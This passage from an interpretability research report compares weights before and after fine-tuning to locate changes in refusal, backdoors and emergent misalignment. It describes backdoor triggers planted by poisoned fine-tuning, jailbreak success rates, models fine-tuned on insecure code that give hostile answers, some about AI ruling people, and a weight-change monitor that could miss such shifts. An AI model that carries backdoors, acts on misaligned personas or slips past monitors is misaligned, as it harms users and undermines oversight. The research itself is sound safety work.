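The two versions have the same architecture, so we can copy any component's weights from one into the other. To restore a set of components, we give them their old weights in the new model. To graft the set, we give the same components their new weights in the old model. If $b$ is how often a model shows the behaviour, the share of the change that each experiment accounts for is

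$$R=\frac{b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{restored}}}{b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}},\qquad G=\frac{b_{\text{grafted}}-b_{\text{old}}}{b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}}.$$

In an invented example, a model agrees with false claims 2% of the time before training and 40% of the time afterwards. Restoring 1% of its components to their pre-training state lowers the rate to 10%, so $R=30/38\approx0.79$. Copying the trained versions of the same components into the old model raises its rate to 12%, so $G=10/38\approx0.26$. These components are needed for most of the change but produce only about a quarter of it on their own.

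Restoring the other 99% of components in the new model gives the same grafted model, so it undoes $1-0.26=0.74$ of the change. The effects of the two restorations add up to more than 100%, so most of the change depends on new weights in both the small set and the rest of the model. The opposite can also happen. If restoring the small set undid only 10% of the change but grafting it produced 70%, either part of the model could produce most of the behaviour without the other.

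These fractions depend on whether they are calculated from rates or log-odds, because rates are compressed near 0% and 100%. The set's new weights raise the rate from 2% to 12% in the old model and from 10% to 40% in the new one. In log-odds these increases are nearly equal (1.90 and 1.79), and $R$ is 0.51 and $G$ is 0.54. The small set may therefore have about the same effect in both models, with the old model starting from a lower rate of agreement. Reporting both scales is safest.

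Mixing weights from two models can also damage the resulting model. If the restored model writes nonsense, it will stop agreeing with false claims only because it is damaged, so we need to check its other abilities. We also need to restore a random set of weights as a control, ideally one that training changed by a similar amount.

Researchers can run the same experiments on activations by giving both models the same text and copying a component's activation from one to the other. A component with unchanged weights can still have a new activation because something earlier in the model changed. Swapping activations therefore tests the path the change takes through the model, rather than where training stored it, which is what swapping weights tests.

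Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that used other tests or only one of these two.

### Changes confined to a few components

The clearest evidence of a localised change comes from backdoors. An attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned data so that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, and then gives the output the attacker wants. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

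Their method trains two masks over the model's units at once. The first must leave a clean model, which answers ordinary prompts as before and ignores the trigger. The second must isolate a backdoor circuit, which gives the attacker's output when the trigger is present but doesn't reproduce the model's normal answers. A further penalty discourages overlap between the two and keeps the backdoor circuit small.

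The resulting circuit had 0.42% of the units. Ablating it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general ability.

This is strong evidence that a small part of the tuned model is necessary for the backdoor. But ablating a unit removes everything it does, including what it did before the attack, whereas restoring its old weights would remove only what the training added. The small loss of general ability suggests that this difference is minor here. The search also optimised the masks for almost exactly the outcome that the researchers then measured. Drori's pruning experiments showed that such a search can find a set that works for reasons unrelated to how the model normally computes. Restoring the old weights in the same 0.42% would help to rule that out.

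A backdoor is also close to the best case for localisation, because it has one trigger and a fixed kind of output, and the attacker wants the model's other behaviour to stay the same. A change in how a model treats its users has no such clear boundary.

Yu and colleagues also looked for a circuit behind ordinary safety training. Ablating 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. They then froze this circuit and fine-tuned the rest of the model to be more helpful, which often weakens safeguards. The model retained 96.5% of its safety. Freezing any part of a model limits how much training can change it, so this result is evidence for the circuit's importance only if freezing a random set of the same size would have preserved less safety.

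*C-ΔΘ*, whose 20% subnetwork for refusal came up at the start of this report, approaches the question from the other side. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, first use EAP-IG to choose the channels that matter most for refusal, and then allow only the weights behind those channels to change:

1. They train one copy of the model, $\theta^+$, to refuse a category of harmful requests.
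2. They train a second copy, $\theta^-$, to comply with the same requests.
3. They subtract one set of weights from the other and add the difference to the original model:

$$\theta'=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta^+-\theta^-),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting cancels much of what the two copies learned in common, such as the style of the training examples.

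The edit is restricted to less than 5% of the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the refusal rate from 42.2% to 75.0% for requests about crime, and only from 1.2% to 1.4% for harmless requests. The same kind of edit without this restriction raised the refusal rate to 74.2% for requests about crime and 18.0% for harmless ones.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six models on five categories of harm. In all 30 combinations of model and category, the restricted edit caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than the unrestricted one. It was slightly less effective on harmful requests, with more refusals in 11 combinations, fewer in 17 and the same number in two. Neither method had much effect in some categories. On requests for legal advice, the restricted edit raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 4.4% to only 28.2%, and the unrestricted edit raised it to 29.0%.

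Like a graft, this method puts new weights for a small set of components into an otherwise old model. Changing under 5% of the weights was enough to produce a large change in refusal. The method kept all the other weights fixed, so this result doesn't show that ordinary safety training uses so few. The 5% figure also follows from the method's 20% setting. The method edits one matrix in each MLP, and in Llama-3.1-8B those matrices hold a little under a quarter of all the weights, so 20% of them is just under 5% of the total.

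The edit could also be selective because it changes fewer weights, rather than because it changes the right ones. Editing a random fifth of the same channels would help distinguish these explanations, and in other experiments described below, random sets did surprisingly well.

### Does ordinary training spread a behaviour out?

When the training is unrestricted, the change may look different. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four pairs of models on maths problems. Each model had about seven billion parameters. In three pairs, the second model had been trained with online reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own attempts and training rewards the good ones. In the fourth, it had been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a prepared set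 of better and worse answers.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that both models in a pair solved, with solutions of similar length. They scored the edges between attention layers and MLPs with edge attribution patching, using zero as the replacement value. They then measured the average size of the scores and their kurtosis, which is high when a few edges have scores far from the rest. The table gives the results on one set of problems, for the longest stretch of each solution that they analysed:

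| Model pair | Training added | Average edge score | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | Online reinforcement learning | +7% | −38% |
| Mistral | Online reinforcement learning | +13% | −23% |
| Distilled Qwen | Online reinforcement learning | +24% | −28% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −4% | −10% |

After online reinforcement learning, a few extreme edges dominated the scores less. This pattern was fairly consistent with longer text, but there were exceptions when the researchers used only the first few tokens of a solution, where the kurtosis of the Mistral pair rose.

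Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from sampling. A model may strengthen several routes to the same answer when it learns from its own varied attempts, and is less likely to when it learns from fixed examples. They also changed how varied the attempts were during training, and the results fitted this explanation.

They also report a third measure, entropy, which mostly rose after reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence that attribution spread out than it appears, because they sort the edge scores into bins by size and calculate the entropy of the bins. The result measures how varied the scores are, not how evenly the edges share the total. If every edge had the same score, attribution would be as diffuse as possible, but this entropy would be zero. The average score is ambiguous too, because larger gradients throughout the model would raise it without engaging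 any new edges. Of the three measures, the fall in kurtosis is the best evidence of spreading.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to copy example answers, may have the opposite effect. When Senthil Kumar fine-tuned models on four simple tasks, attribution became more concentrated by Zhang and colleagues' measures. The participation ratio also fell in 23 of 32 combinations of model and task, typically to about three-quarters of its starting value. He also tried reinforcement learning on the same tasks, but the results were inconclusive. Some evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning spreads attribution and SFT concentrates it, but the two findings come from different tasks and models, and neither concerns safety.

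Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, published in September, compared training methods on refusal itself. They started from three base models, which had no chat training, and trained each in three ways:

- **SFT**, on example answers to harmful and harmless requests.
- **Reasoning SFT**, where each example first explains why the request is safe or harmful.
- **ORPO**, a method that also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

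They then patched the most influential layers, attention heads and MLPs to see which affected refusal, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The results varied with both the method and the model:

| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Main components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | One attention head, which works against refusal |
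| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 42.8% | One late MLP |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | Several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% | All tested components, about equally |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 0.8% | MLPs, unevenly |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | All tested components, about equally |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 35.3% | 62.4% | Late MLPs |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 24.0% | One late MLP, which works against refusal |
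| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | Late MLPs |

The harmless requests in this test were ones written to look harmful, so the rates are higher than they would be in normal use.

In Llama, the components responsible for refusal differed considerably depending on whether the same base model was trained with SFT, ORPO or reasoning SFT. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods. The refusal directions also differed, and in every model the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction.

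Nguyen and colleagues argue that these differences help explain which attacks succeed. They attribute the weakness of the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma against role-play and similar attacks to a concentration of refusal in attention heads. That may be right for Llama, but they report that refusal in the SFT version of Gemma was spread evenly across components. Refusal was spread just as evenly in the ORPO version of Gemma, yet only 3.4% of jailbreaks succeeded against it, compared with 44.2% against the SFT version. A more even spread of refusal therefore doesn't explain why the ORPO version was more robust.

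The component rankings also call for some caution. Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts many times and checked how well the rankings agreed. The rank correlation was 0.93 for reasoning SFT in Gemma, but only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. Some instability is natural if the effects are about equal, since a little noise will reorder them. But the same Gemma model also switched from refusing to complying on 18 of the 256 harmless prompts between two runs with the same settings.

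SFT also used more training prompts than ORPO (20,000 compared with 11,179), so the training method may not be the only cause of the differences. Nguyen and colleagues ranked components but did not measure how many are needed to reach a stated level of faithfulness, so "spread evenly" describes only the components they tested.

Training doesn't always replace the mechanism behind refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to later versions. The SFT version then refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did with the same direction added. The direction worked less well in the finished chat model, which had also gone through DPO. The best layer for extracting the direction was layer 11 in all three versions, but the best token position moved closer to the end of the prompt with each stage of training.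 Later components in the SFT version evidently still respond to a signal that existed before the model learned to refuse, so SFT may have changed when the model produces that signal more than how the signal causes a refusal.

### Circuits that move during training

Many methods for updating a model first locate the components behind a skill, then train only those and freeze the rest. This assumes that the same components matter before and during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by tracing circuits repeatedly while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their main tasks included arithmetic, Boolean logic and judging a sentence's sentiment, and the models also had to maintain their performance on general questions.

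The circuits changed considerably, even for a task that the model already did with over 85% accuracy. The effects of attention components changed more than those of MLPs. The researchers measured this with circuit distance, which adds up how much the effect of every edge changed:

$$\text{CD}=\sum_{\text{edges}}\left|I_{\text{after}}-I_{\text{before}}\right|.$$

A large distance doesn't always mean that a circuit has moved, though. Suppose two edges have effects of 3 and 1. If training doubles both, to 6 and 2, the distance is $3+1=4$. If it swaps them, to 1 and 3, the distance is $2+2=4$ as well, but only the swap changes which edge is more important. The researchers also measured how well circuits from different samples of the data agreed, and attention circuits did worse on this measure too. Some of the apparent movement in attention circuits may therefore be noise.

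The training experiments are more informative because they don't depend on this measure. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B in three ways: updating everything, updating only the 800 components (single weight matrices) in the circuit they had already found, and updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. On arithmetic, updating only the circuit gave better accuracy than updating everything, but no better than updating the random set. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer components, and knowing where the skill was located seems to have added little.

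The result was clearly better when the researchers instead picked the components from the circuit in a fully trained copy. This suggests that a change has a location that matters, and that the circuit from before training is a poor guide to it. The method isn't practical, because it requires doing the training first, but the finding is fairly encouraging for someone comparing two finished versions, because they already have the later circuit.

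Researchers had met a similar problem a few years earlier when editing facts in language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and others used patching to find where GPT models recall facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Patching had the strongest effects in middle-layer MLPs, and the team could change a fact by editing one of them. The edits seemed to work because they were made where patching had located the fact.

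Peter Hase and others tested that conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that patching results were almost no help in predicting which layer would give the best edit, and that edits often worked in layers where patching had not located the fact. This makes sense because an edit only needs to write a strong enough new signal somewhere that later layers will read it, and can leave the old fact intact wherever the model stores it.

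Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why locating components still seems to help in later work on editing facts and on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge. These tasks depend mostly on MLPs, whose circuits change less, so an old circuit is still roughly right. They compared unlearning of biological knowledge with unlearning of induction, the pattern-copying skill described earlier:

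| Trained components | Biology forgotten | General accuracy kept | Induction forgotten | General accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random set | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The located circuit beat the random set by about two points on biology and less than one on induction. The explanation predicts this order, but the differences are small.

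Hase and others asked where to intervene, but a successful edit in one layer doesn't show that training stored the behaviour there. The edit by Kasliwal and colleagues could likewise succeed in components that ordinary safety training would barely change. To find out, we would need to restore those components in a normally trained model.

### A simple change in many weights

A change can be simple in a model's activations and still be spread over an enormous number of weights. Low-rank adapters are the easiest way to see this. They are small add-ons that let people fine-tune a model cheaply. The smallest kind, a rank-one adapter, changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two vectors:

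$$W'=W+b\,a^\top,\qquad W'x=Wx+(a\cdot x)\,b.$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs $x$ trigger the change, and $b$ is the direction the adapter adds to the output. One of the MLP matrices in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so a rank-one adapter can change all 58.7 million of its weights. But 18,432 numbers describe the whole change, and it moves the output along only one direction. Restoring a random 1% of the changed weights would undo about 1% of the effect on the activations, whereas removing the direction $b$ from what the adapter adds would undo all of it.

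The same can happen across layers. If each of 32 layers learns to add 0.25 along the same direction of the residual stream, the total is 8. Removing that direction at the end cancels the entire change, but restoring one layer's original weights removes only 1/32 of it. The change is localised in the activations but diffuse in the weights, so tests on activations and tests on weights would give different results.

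In emergent misalignment, narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Some of these answers were about how AI should rule over people. The broad change didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter.

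In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and others at OpenAI looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the narrow training. Several features had become more active. The most important was one they called a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to text from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned model away from it reduced the misalignment.

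These two experiments resemble grafting and restoring, except that they change a feature's activation instead of a component's weights. Together they are good evidence that much of the change acts through a few features. They don't show which weights training altered to activate those features. The researchers also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, as we might expect if the model's other dispositions were mostly intact.

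Work with small open models examined changes to the weights more directly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical answers. They reproduced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter in one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a change to one layer can be enough to alter behaviour broadly. But as with circuit-restricted editing, the researchers chose in advance where the change could occur. Full fine-tuning could produce the same behaviour through small changes in every layer.

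*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a companion paper by the same group, partly fills this gap. The researchers took a direction for misalignment from the activations of one fine-tuned model and removed it from the activations of others that had larger adapters and different training data. Misalignment fell sharply in those models too. This suggests that different narrow training sets shift the model's activations in much the same direction, even when the weight changes have little in common.

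Later experiments by the group investigated why training on narrow data can change a model's behaviour broadly. They could train a model to give bad advice on just one subject, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The broad version fitted the training data with a smaller change to the model, and small random disturbances did less to undo it. This suggests that the simplest change training can make sometimes has the widest effects. A monitor that looked for large or widespread changes to the weights could miss such a change.

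### A smaller circuit for the same behaviour

The size of a circuit can also change while the behaviour stays the same. The eight-fold reductions that Senthil Kumar reports in *Circuit Condensation* come from a training method designed to produce exactly this. It leaves the original weights fixed, adds a low-rank adapter, and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the edges still in the circuit by their importance, using a version of EAP-IG.
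2. Remove the lowest-ranked 30%, using counterfactual ablation.
3. Train the adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduces the output probabilities of the original model.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full model and prediction on other text gets no more than 5% worse. Otherwise, go back and try a smaller cut.

Training the adapter to match the original model's probabilities, and not just to give the right answers, makes it less likely to learn the task from scratch in the remaining edges.

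The circuits were smaller than those from the best existing search method in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the adapter, the circuits were on average 7.4 times larger, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights rather than from searching more carefully. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also shrank the circuits, but only to about half their original size.

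Condensing the circuit for indirect object identification typically reduced the number of edges that task needed to one-sixteenth of what it had been, while the circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size. Removing edges at random worked badly, and training the adapter without removing any left attribution about as concentrated as before.

The behaviour hardly changed. The condensed circuits typically chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of new examples. In 10 of the 11 testable combinations, they also predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits of the same size taken from that model. The larger circuit found in the original model typically contained all the edges in the condensed one, so the method was not picking edges arbitrarily.

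If a circuit shrinks from 400 edges to 50 after this training, that doesn't show that the model has learned a new way of doing the task, or that it now does the task more or less often. A developer interested in behaviour would have to measure behaviour as well as circuit size. Behaviour is just as likely to change while circuit size stays the same. For example, a rare behaviour can become common because one early component now triggers an existing circuit more often.

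The edge count also excludes the adapter, which can change the computation inside every remaining component. A three-edge circuit may therefore perform more computation per edge than the circuit it replaced.

Condensing also typically made prediction about 9% worse on general text that the method had not used for its own checks, which exceeds the 5% it allows on its own test text. The reductions averaged 8.1-fold but varied widely between tasks. They were about 18-fold for induction and indirect object identification, 5-fold for subject–verb agreement and under 3-fold for completing Python documentation. All four tasks have answers one token long, and the largest model had four billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that training can condense refusal or sycophancy in this way without changing when the model refuses or flatters.
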